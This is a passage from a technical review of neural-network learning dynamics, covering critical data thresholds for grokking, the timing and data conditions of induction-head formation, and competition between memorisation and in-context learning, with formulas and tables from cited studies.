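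Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the efficiency account. When data is scarce, a network that already has the general algorithm goes back to memorising, as the account predicts. If scarce data only stopped networks from switching between the two algorithms, the network would keep the general one. But efficiency alone does not explain why a network starting from random weights needs about twice as much data as one that starts with the general circuit. A plausible explanation is that addition modulo 113 has two thresholds. Below roughly 1,000 pairs, the general circuit would no longer be the more efficient one. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, it would be more efficient but hard to reach from a random start.

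### Training below the threshold

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the threshold higher, at about 25 per cent of the pairs for addition and subtraction. Their networks trained on 20 per cent of the pairs modulo 107 had not generalised after 30,000 steps. Yet 20 per cent is about 2,290 pairs, more than some of Varma's networks needed. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, also saw grokking modulo 113 with 2,000 pairs, but not with 1,500.

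| Source | What the threshold marks | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Partial loss of a general circuit already present (70 per cent accuracy) | 6–8% |
| Varma and colleagues | Partial generalisation from scratch (70 per cent accuracy) | about 16% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Generalisation from scratch | 12–16% |
| Singh and colleagues | Generalisation from scratch, at most 30,000 steps | about 25% |
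| Bi and colleagues | Change in internal representation, at most 40,000 steps | 39–42% |

These experiments differ in loss function, optimiser settings, architecture and training length, so no single factor explains the spread. A critical fraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training procedure used to measure it.

Singh and colleagues also found a way to make networks generalise with less data. They first trained a "teacher" network modulo 113 until it grokked, then used distillation, training a "student" modulo 107 to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the right answers. With 20 per cent of the pairs, the student generalised quickly, even without weight decay, and its norm rose throughout.

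Singh and colleagues take this as evidence against explanations based on weight decay and shrinking norms. It shows that generalisation can happen without either. It is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, which concerns the score a circuit produces relative to its norm, because the score and the norm can rise together. The teacher's probabilities also contain information about modular arithmetic that the bare answers lack, so the student had more to learn from than the same number of bare answers would provide.

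### Finite-size tests with the prime as task size

If the threshold is a phase transition in the physicists' sense, the change should keep sharpening as the system grows. In March 2026, Bi and colleagues tested this by increasing *p* while using the same two-layer transformer. They trained 50 copies with different starting weights for every combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions. A closer sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

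Their order parameter, *m*, is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the network's internal vectors along the five strongest directions to the variance along all the others. It is high when the network organises its representation around a few strong patterns, such as the circles.

The crossing test combines the 50 copies into one number, where angle brackets denote an average over copies:

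U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

U is 2/3 if all copies have the same *m*, and 1/3 if half have an *m* of zero and the rest share a positive value. In a phase transition, the curves of U against training fraction for different primes should cross at a common point. They crossed near 0.39 in the first sweep, with a spread of 0.057 between pairs of primes, and near 0.42 in the closer sweep, with a spread of 0.019. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with *p*.

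Bi and colleagues also measured how much *m* varied between copies. This variation peaks near the threshold. In a phase transition the peak should keep growing as a power of *p*, while in a smooth crossover it should level off. They fitted a two-parameter curve of each kind and compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The growing curve scored better by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second. On the usual interpretation, a gap of 16.8 means the data support the growing curve about 4,400 times as strongly. But the comparison covers only one formula for levelling off, and the closer sweep provides only six peaks, one for each prime.

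Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition was first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two distinct states coexist at the threshold, while in a continuous one the states merge there. For the largest primes, U dipped below zero, which can happen when a minority of copies have changed and the rest have not. This suggests a first-order transition, but the values of *m* formed a single cluster rather than the two that coexisting states should produce.

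The prime *p* is the size of the task, not of the model. All these networks had the same width and depth, so the results don't show whether a larger model would need more or less data. Bi and colleagues expect the fixed network's limited capacity to start to matter for much larger primes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also uses *p* as its "system size", with primes from 29 to 97.

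A constant fraction also means that the number of pairs grows rapidly with *p*. Forty per cent is about 8,900 pairs when *p* is 149 and 63,000 when it is 397. The efficiency account could explain this growth if the general circuit became less efficient as *p* increased. Varma and colleagues ran all their modular arithmetic tasks at *p* = 113, so their results do not show whether it does.

### Does the threshold move with model size?

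Zhu and colleagues varied model size directly. Their main test was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Despite the paper's title, the models were small transformer classifiers, not models that predict the next token. To induce grokking, the researchers multiplied the initial weights by ten and used weak weight decay. In one run, test accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for about 350,000 steps, then jumped to 87 per cent.

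Zhu and colleagues then trained models with hidden sizes from 16 to 256 on increasing fractions of the reviews. Larger models needed a larger fraction to reach high accuracy, and adding layers had the same effect. They conclude that the critical dataset size increases with model size. But accuracy changed much more gradually with dataset size than it did for modular addition, so the critical size is harder to determine.

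The inflated starting weights may explain part of this result. Under the standard initialisation that Zhu and colleagues scaled up, a wider network starts with a larger total norm. In their formula, the time to generalise grows with the ratio of the starting norm to the norm of the general solution. A wider model therefore takes longer to generalise unless the solution's norm grows as fast as the starting norm, and a fixed training length could make it appear to need more data. The finding is reasonable evidence about this training recipe but weak evidence about larger models in general.

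More recent experiments vary width or depth for other purposes. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares depths and architectures on addition modulo 97, always with the same 1,882 training pairs. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) trains networks of three and four layers on 50 to 80 per cent of the pairs, well above the thresholds in the table. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) varies width on addition modulo 59 to measure how disturbances spread through the gradients.

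Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, varied the hidden width from 20 to 500 units and found that learning happened anywhere between epochs 12 and 134. The task was XOR, which has only four inputs, and the networks trained on all of them. Width clearly affected the timing, but there was no critical dataset size to measure because no data was held out. Measuring how the threshold depends on model size would require training networks across a grid of widths and training fractions, for long enough to distinguish slow networks from those that never generalise.

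### Forecasting grokking

The same difficulty affects early warnings. A useful warning has to appear before test accuracy rises, and not appear in runs that never generalise. Nanda's measures show that the circuit grows for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps, so it could in principle be detected early, but calculating these measures requires knowing the finished circuit's frequencies.

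In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tried a signal that does not need this knowledge. At each step, they recorded the probabilities a network gave to the correct answers for 100 training pairs. They fitted a linear model to recent changes in these probabilities and raised an alarm when the linear model's error stayed above ten times its usual level.

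On new runs of modular addition, the alarm came in time for four of the five networks that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also went off for six of the twelve that did not grok, so most of the alarms were false. A more sensitive setting detected all five but gave false alarms on eleven of the twelve. On another set of random starts, the original setting detected none of the networks that grokked. The lead times would also be shorter if Wang and colleagues had counted back from the step at which test accuracy began to rise, rather than the step at which it reached 99 per cent.

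*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires its signal to exceed both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum, to guard against early noise. Its tasks are SCAN, which turns commands into action sequences, and Dyck, which involves matching brackets.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a larger evaluation, which scored forecasts on 466 grokking runs. For networks that classify handwritten digits, the best method gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay. It raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure and would never generalise. Howe counts these separately from runs that ended too soon, where an alarm may be correct but early.

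The method failed when Howe changed the training procedure. Some of the new runs generalised even though the norm was held at values where ordinary runs never did. A forecast based on the norm gave no warning in these runs, and the best method also lost its advance warning because it used the norm to suppress false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, though it was more prone to false alarms.

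On modular arithmetic and similar tasks, no method kept false alarms to 5 per cent. Some networks built much of the right structure but never generalised, and they gave stronger signals of progress than successful networks did before their jump to generalisation. Another signal, which needed no correct answers, had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test with criteria fixed in advance, it raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe found that it had mostly detected the changes to the training procedure.

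## Induction heads in language-model pretraining

A network in a grokking experiment trains on the same small table thousands of times. A language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, yet its induction heads also form abruptly.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. No model saw the same text twice. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, since a model that uses its context well should predict the later token much better. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. The large models were only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training when the difference reached 0.4. A difference of this size means the correct token gets about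 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot pass information from one head to another, showed neither. Individual predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

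To test whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix information about the preceding token into its matching step, so that induction heads could form in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small models without feedforward blocks eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it shows only that the heads form when in-context learning improves, in runs with only about 15 checkpoints each. Another possibility is that the models learn to combine heads across layers at this point, and that induction heads are just one result.

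Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection in a model with a billion weights. They left the training text unchanged but excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, which was 31.7 per cent of the tokens. Only one of the 128 heads ever gave more than 80 per cent of its attention to the token an induction head should find, compared with 12 in an ordinary run, and the abrupt transition disappeared. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference.

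The model could still learn from examples when it could not copy the answer from them, as in completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Across 34 tasks of this kind, it averaged 19.5 per cent, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent. When the examples never included the target answer, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. Both models are weak on many of these tasks, but the result is evidence against the idea that induction heads underlie most in-context learning. Much of the jump that Olsson and colleagues measured probably reflects copying, which is useful for nearly a third of the tokens in this training text.

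### Locating the transition

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the transition can be predicted from the training settings. They identify induction heads by a score for prefix matching. On a sequence of *n* random tokens, usually 50, repeated once, the score averages the attention that a head gives to the token it should copy:

prefix-matching score = average over i = n + 1, ..., 2n of the attention from position i to position i − n + 1

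A perfect induction head scores 1. Aoyama and colleagues use the best score of any head in the model. In very short contexts, a head can score well by chance because it has few positions to choose from, so they estimate that a score must reach 0.72 to be convincing in a context of four tokens.

Most of their runs used a GPT-2-style model with 50 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on a billion tokens of English web text from CC-100. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also added models with 125 and 350 million weights, and six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They had 35 models after excluding those with contexts too short for induction heads to form.

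For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the score over the course of training and took the first join as the emergence point. This marks the start of the rise, when the head is still far from fully formed. The model's accuracy at continuing the sequence rises later, because a prediction counts as correct only when the right token ranks first. With a batch size of 512, the model seemed from its accuracy to have failed to learn the task, although the average rank of the right token had improved abruptly.

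### The timing law

The number of updates *U* before induction heads emerge depends on the number of sequences per batch, *B*, and the number of tokens per sequence, *C*:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The numerator is about 574,000. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205, which gives 2,800 updates. Each update processes 16 × 1,024 tokens, so the heads should emerge after about 46 million tokens. With a batch size of 512, the predicted number of updates falls to 780, but they process about 400 million tokens.

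The table compares the formula with the average emergence points for six settings, each of which Aoyama and colleagues trained from three random starts.

| Batch size | Context | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million |
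| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million |

A change to the training setup can make induction heads emerge earlier when measured in updates but later when measured in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before emergence by 23 per cent but increases the number of tokens by 55 per cent. Doubling the context length reduces updates by 35 per cent and increases tokens by 30 per cent. This helps explain why published estimates of the emergence point range from 64 million tokens to several billion.

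The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the law's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by *B* and *C*, so both counts include the factor *BC*, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. Some of the agreement is therefore automatic. In a stricter test, the law was fitted to 28 models and used to predict the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, it explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation, which is still good for a formula with three constants.

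The exponents are less certain. Fitted only to the six settings in the table, they average 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should cut the number of updates by 35 per cent, but the observed cut is 11 per cent. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 should cut it by 40 per cent, but the observed cut is 16 per cent. The benefit of processing more tokens per update seems to level off, which a power law cannot represent.

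Earlier emergence of induction heads does not always lead to a better model. With a context length of 1,024 tokens and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, larger batches made the transition happen earlier, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### Does model size affect the timing?

Aoyama and colleagues dropped model size from their formula because its effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.966). The estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. Under that interval, a model with 7 billion weights could need anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as one with 50 million, which is 140 times smaller. This rules out a large effect of model size, but not a moderate one. All the models above 350 million weights are from the Pythia family and share one batch size and context length.

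Larger models did tend to learn earlier in the Pythia comparison by Baherwani and colleagues, where some small copies never learned. The two results are compatible if size has a modest effect on when models learn and a larger effect on how likely they are to learn at all. The timing law cannot capture the effect on likelihood, because its data exclude the settings in which no heads formed.

### Frequency and reliability

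Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues used natural text and varied the share of sequences that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. With a higher share, the prefix-matching score rose faster and ended higher. No induction heads formed when the share was 30 per cent. The rise tended to start earlier with more repetition, but the difference was not significant. In the toy model of sparse attention, by contrast, repetition clearly shortens the plateau.

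To describe repetition more precisely, they defined two measures. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token has the same successor as before. For example, consider this sequence of ten tokens:

A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A leads to B again, and the second E leads to F again. The second B leads to E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four tokens therefore have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

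Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. They generated the training text from the pair statistics of real English, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 64. The first half of each sequence had no repeated tokens, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability.

The results divide the grid into two regions, one where induction heads form and one where they do not. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the final scores. The line where the predicted score is one half is:

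reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The reliability required for induction heads to form falls steeply as frequency increases, then flattens. It is 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.16 at 0.9. These thresholds are approximate, since induction heads formed with a reliability of 0.3 at a frequency of 0.1.

Reliability matters beyond its effect on the number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives nine repeated pairs per hundred tokens, and so does a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case. In the fitted curve, the coefficient for reliability is more than 2.5 times the coefficient for frequency.

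A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose pair statistics already give the earlier successor a probability of 0.05. If the reliability is 0.9, raising that probability to its true value lowers the loss by about 2.4 at each opportunity. If the reliability is 0.1, the gain is only about 0.02, because a different token usually follows. Even if the less reliable text has a frequency of 0.9 and the more reliable text a frequency of 0.1, so that the former offers nine times as many opportunities, its total gain is still about thirteen times smaller. At a reliability of 0.05, copying would add nothing to the pair statistics.

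The grid shows outcomes after a fixed amount of training, so some failures close to the line could be plateaus that would have ended in a longer run.

### What artificial languages add

The 60 models all learned from English pair statistics. To find out which properties of those statistics matter, Aoyama and colleagues constructed nine artificial languages that differed in three ways:

- **Local dependency:** whether the next token depends on the current one.
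- **Categories:** whether tokens fall into groups with similar successors, as nouns and verbs do.
- **Overall token frequencies:** uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, which is typical of natural languages, a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

No language produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1, while every language with local dependency did when both were 0.9, whatever its other properties. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the Zipfian language with both local dependency and categories produced them. These two measures of repetition therefore do not quite determine the boundary, because a language's other properties can shift it.

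Local dependency seemed necessary for induction heads when measured by the prefix-matching score, but not by other measures. In some languages without it, heavy repetition still produced heads that raised the score of the right token, and the models could continue repeated sequences. The generator makes tokens repeat, so the text has some dependency even when the language itself has none. Aoyama and colleagues do not know why these heads score poorly on prefix matching, and suggest that the heads may work in another way.

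### Applying the boundary to real text

The boundary does not transfer directly to natural text. The table gives average frequencies and reliabilities for four text collections, using sequences of 64 tokens from the GPT-2 tokeniser. It also gives the reliability that the fitted line would require.

| Collection | Frequency | Reliability | Required by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
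| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

CC-100 is far below the line, yet the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on it with a context of 64 did form induction heads. Part of the mismatch arises because the generated text has repetition only in the second half of each sequence, so its average over the whole sequence is lower than its nominal frequency. Correcting for this does not fully remove the mismatch. A more likely explanation is that repetition is uneven in natural text, whereas the generator applies the same rate to every token. Names and technical terms recur reliably, while common words have many different successors, so a low average can include many highly predictable repeats.

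The effect of model size on this boundary is also unknown. Aoyama and colleagues tested the timing law on models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, but measured the boundary only in the two-layer model with 50 million weights and a context of 64. A larger model might form induction heads from rarer or less reliable repetition, even if size hardly affects the timing when repetition is plentiful. Şahin and colleagues show that a model with a billion weights also needs the learning signal from repeated pairs, and found similar trends at 2.8 billion. But they removed nearly all of that signal, so their experiment does not locate a threshold.

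### Changing the amount of repetition

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the weight that training gives to repetition. They estimated how strongly each token in the training text affects each attention head, then used these estimates to find the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters. Giving those tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

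The timing of the extra weight also matters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that extra weight on repeated patterns sped up the formation of induction heads much more when it began as the circuit was starting to form than when it began earlier. This may be because copying is of little use before the previous-token head exists. An experiment by Şahin and colleagues supports this part of the feedback between the two heads. They copied the output of an early layer, which contained previous-token heads, from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The best prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122 without any training.

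The same influence study tracked how training Pythia models on some repeated patterns affects their loss on others. This influence began to strengthen around step 128. For Pythia's batch size and context, the timing law gives an emergence point of about 390 updates, so the internal change may begin well before the prefix-matching score starts to rise.

More repetition can strengthen induction heads without improving the model. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to a billion weights and inserted short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. They placed such a sequence before half of the natural passages at the start of training, then steadily reduced this share to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

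The inserted sequences increased induction-head activity but hardly changed performance on standard few-shot tests. On simpler tasks, such as choosing or transforming a word, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. When Sabry and Belz removed the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, performance fell most in the models trained only on natural text. The extra repetition seems to have spread copying over many redundant heads, whereas models trained on natural text relied more on fewer heads. The prefix-matching score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on a circuit.

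### Longer contexts: faster or slower?

In language-model pretraining, induction heads form after fewer updates when the context is longer. With a batch size of 16, increasing the context length from 64 to 2,048 tokens reduced the observed number of updates before they formed from about 20,300 to 2,900. On the associative recall task in *The emergence of sparse attention*, a longer list of pairs had the opposite effect.

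Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive a similar slowdown mathematically. Their simplified two-layer transformer reads *N* item-label pairs and must give the label of one of the items. They prove that gradient descent changes only 19 quantities in this network, and find in experiments that three are enough to form the induction head. The three emerge in a fixed order:

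1. **The output layer learns to pass on labels.** As in the toy model of sparse attention, uniform attention dilutes the learning signal, here to about 1/N of its full strength, so this step takes a time proportional to *N*.
2. **The later head learns to match the queried item.** To do this, it needs the earlier head to have copied each item to its label. The untrained earlier head does so only weakly, at a strength of about 1/N. This dilution multiplies the first one, so the signal is proportional to 1/N² and the step takes a time proportional to *N*².
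3. **The earlier head learns to attend to the right item.** The other two parts now work, so its learning signal is strong and it develops quickly.

The total time is proportional to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples it. The proof assumes that all three quantities start at zero, the inputs do not overlap and the query always concerns the last pair. The exponent of 2 is nevertheless close to the 2.25 measured for associative recall, and it supports the suggestion in *The emergence of sparse attention* that each of the two attention patterns adds its own dependence on length.

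Lengthening the context has different effects in the two kinds of experiment. In the synthetic tasks, each sequence contains one query, and extra pairs add only distractors. In language modelling, the model makes a prediction at every position, so doubling the context doubles the number of predictions per update. Longer contexts also contain more repetition. In CC-100, lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the frequency from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14, which gives about five times as many repeated pairs per token.

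Aoyama and colleagues reconcile the results by arguing that a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repetition, which both speed up the formation of induction heads, but also makes the right token harder to find. The benefits usually outweigh this difficulty in their pretraining runs, while the synthetic tasks isolate the difficulty. Muşat and colleagues add that the effective context may be shorter than the nominal one when repeated items occur close together, a property called burstiness.

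The timing law can roughly separate these effects. If the context doubles and the batch size halves, the number of tokens per update stays the same, but the law still predicts 16 per cent fewer updates. More tokens per update therefore cannot be the whole explanation. However, the exponents from the six repeated settings give a reduction of only about 8 per cent, so the net benefit of context length itself is small and uncertain.

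Longer contexts may also stop helping beyond some length. In a series with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads appeared to emerge later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the gains from more tokens and more repetition level off while the right token keeps getting harder to find, in which case the timing law would hold only for shorter contexts. They consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it. A direct test would add distractors to natural text while holding the number of predictions per update and the amount of repetition constant.

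## Classifying items from memory or from context

When a language model completes a name correctly, it is often unclear whether it copied the name from earlier in the text or recalled it from training. The item-label task makes the difference measurable. The network sees a list of *N* labelled items and must then label a query item. The items come from *K* classes, each with a fixed label, so the network can recall the query's label from its weights or, if the query's class is in the list, copy it from there.

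Classifying from memory and classifying from context both work on the training data, so researchers use two other tests to tell them apart. One uses new classes with arbitrary labels, which the network cannot have memorised. The other uses a query from a familiar class that does not appear in the context, so the network has no label to copy.

### Burstiness and the number of classes

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of eight labelled images of handwritten characters. They varied burstiness, the clustering of repeated items. In a bursty list, the query's class and one other class each appeared three times, so the model could not simply choose the most common label. The other lists contained random images, and the query's class was usually absent.

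A higher share of bursty lists strengthened in-context learning and weakened memorisation. With the share fixed at 90 per cent, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. Rotating and flipping the characters raised the number of classes to 12,800 and improved in-context learning further. But some characters look the same after a rotation or flip, so one image could have several labels, which also favours in-context learning.

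Having more classes slows memorisation partly because each class appears less often. But even for the same number of exposures to each class, the model with 1,600 classes memorised much more slowly. More varied images within each class also favoured in-context learning, because they hampered memorisation more than copying.

When all classes were equally common, no model kept the ability to classify items both from memory and from context. Models could keep both abilities when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution. With an exponent of 1, the most common class appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. At this exponent, the model memorised the ten most common classes and could still learn new ones from context, but it never memorised the rare ones.

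### Three nested steps

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a classifier on top. The lists had eight items, and there were 32 possible labels. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly at first, as the network learned to guess one of the eight labels in the list, which raises accuracy from 3 to 12.5 per cent. Accuracy then jumped as the induction circuit formed.

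Reddy explains the jump with a model that has three adjustable numbers:

- β₁ is how strongly each label attends to the item just before it.
- α is how strongly the query attends to a label whose recorded item matches it.
- ξ is how well the classifier turns a copied label into the right output.

With *L* possible labels, the loss is:

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

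z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = αe^(β₁)/(e^(β₁) + N)

All three numbers start at zero, where the loss is log 32, or 3.47. At that point only ξ has a gradient, of size (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or 0.044. As ξ grows, the last term in the loss shrinks, and the loss approaches log 8, or 2.08, the value for guessing among the labels in the list. Once ξ is large, small changes in α and β₁ have a large effect, and the loss drops steeply. Muşat and colleagues later derived a similar learning order for their induction head, starting with the output layer.

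The initial gradient disappears when *L* equals *N*, because every list then contains every label and guessing among them gains nothing. In this case, only two of Reddy's six runs learned to use the context, and the other four settled on a worse solution. Learning to guess among the labels therefore gives the network a route to the full circuit.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

Reddy tracked measures of the circuit as it formed, which shows the order of events but not which parts depend on which. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested for these dependencies by clamping, which means fixing part of a network's computation at its correct value from the first training step and letting the rest learn. If the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, the rest must contain at least two parts that depend on each other. If the loss falls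 smoothly, the rest probably contains only one part.

Their two-layer transformer received lists of two labelled characters and a query. The labels changed at random from one list to the next, so the model could not solve the task by memorising them.

| Fixed from the start | Loss while the rest trained |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
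| The whole previous-token step | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits must develop together: the previous-token step, matching the query to an earlier item, and copying the label to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. The loss of a toy model with the same behaviour depends on the product of three quantities, so the gradient for each is proportional to the product of the other two. Each improves smoothly if the others are already in place.

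More classes delayed the matching sub-circuit but not the copying one, while more labels did the reverse. Either change made the whole circuit form later, so the delay alone does not show which sub-circuit was slow.

The network also formed more induction heads than it needed. Removing the strongest one from the trained network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. When the researchers allowed only one head in the second layer throughout training, the network still learned the task, but more slowly. Spare heads can therefore speed up a circuit's formation even when the finished circuit does not need them.

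Some tasks need more than copying. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used three tasks that gave the same items different labels, so the network had to work out from the list which task applied. Accuracy paused at 30 to 40 per cent and again at about 75 per cent before reaching 100 per cent, and a different attention pattern formed at each jump. With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, although the attention patterns still changed abruptly.

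### How memorisation starves the in-context circuit

Nguyen and Reddy studied what happens when the network can also solve the task by memorisation. In their version, each token contains an item and its label, so the network needs no previous-token head and one attention layer is enough. A three-layer feedforward block follows the attention layer. The items are random vectors of 63 numbers, each with one of two labels, and each list contains 100 items.

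They simplified this network with two assumptions. The first is that the attention layer and the feedforward block produce separate scores, which the network adds together. The block sees only the query, so it can recall a label but not copy one. The second is that two numbers describe the attention layer: β, which measures how strongly the query attends to a matching item, and *w*, which measures how strongly the copied label affects the output. Early in training, these change at the following rates:

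dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

As in the toy model of sparse attention, *w* and β speed up each other's growth, and a longer list dilutes the signal for both. The new factor is c₁, the average probability that the feedforward block assigns to the wrong label of a training item. It starts at one half and falls towards 0 as the block memorises the labels. The factor c₂ starts at about one half and rises towards 1, but has little effect at first.

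Because c₁ multiplies both rates, memorisation slows the growth of the whole in-context circuit. Once the block gives the right label a probability of 99 per cent on average, c₁ is 0.01 and the circuit grows at a fiftieth of its initial speed for the same *w* and β. Until the in-context circuit forms, the attention layer contributes very little to the output, so the block memorises at nearly the same pace as it would alone, and researchers can measure that pace separately.

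### The condition for in-context learning

Suppose *w* starts at zero and β at a small value β₀. Ignoring the c₂ term and dividing the second equation by the first gives dβ/dw = w, so β = β₀ + w²/2. The sparse-attention model has the same relation between attention and weight. Substituting this into the first equation and integrating from w = 0 to infinity gives the condition for the circuit to form by time *t*:

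2∫c₁ dt = √(2π)Ne^(−β₀)

The left side works like a clock that slows down as memorisation proceeds. With no memorisation, c₁ stays at one half and the clock keeps ordinary time. For a list of 100 items and β₀ = 0, the circuit then forms after about 250 units of time. (The theory does not fix how many training steps make up one unit.)

Let I_K be the clock's total reading if training on *K* items continues forever. In-context learning wins if the circuit can form within that total:

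√(2π)Ne^(−β₀) < I_K

If the feedforward block cannot memorise all the items, c₁ never reaches zero and I_K is infinite, so the in-context circuit always forms eventually and the threshold in *K* is a capacity limit. If the block can memorise all the items, I_K is finite and measures how long memorisation takes. The threshold then comes from kinetic competition, because the in-context circuit must form before memorisation removes its learning signal.

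Whether the circuit forms can depend on a small difference in I_K. If c₁ falls exponentially, I_K equals the time constant of the fall. With lists of 100 items and β₀ = 0, the circuit forms after about 290 units of time when I_K is 1,000, after 540 when I_K is 300, and after 865 when I_K is 260, but it never forms when I_K is 250.

### Predicting how the threshold scales

Nguyen and Reddy trained isolated feedforward blocks to memorise between 500 and 50,000 items. In every case c₁ fell fast enough for the memorisation time, I_K, to be finite, so capacity did not set the threshold. I_K grows as *K* to the power 0.7, where *K* is the number of items, so ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorise.

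At the threshold K*, the two sides of the condition are equal, so *N* is proportional to K* to the power 0.7. Solving for K* gives:

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) = N^1.43

Doubling the list's length should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times. The threshold was near 10,000 items for lists of 100, so it should be about 27,000 for lists of 200 and 3,700 for lists of 50.

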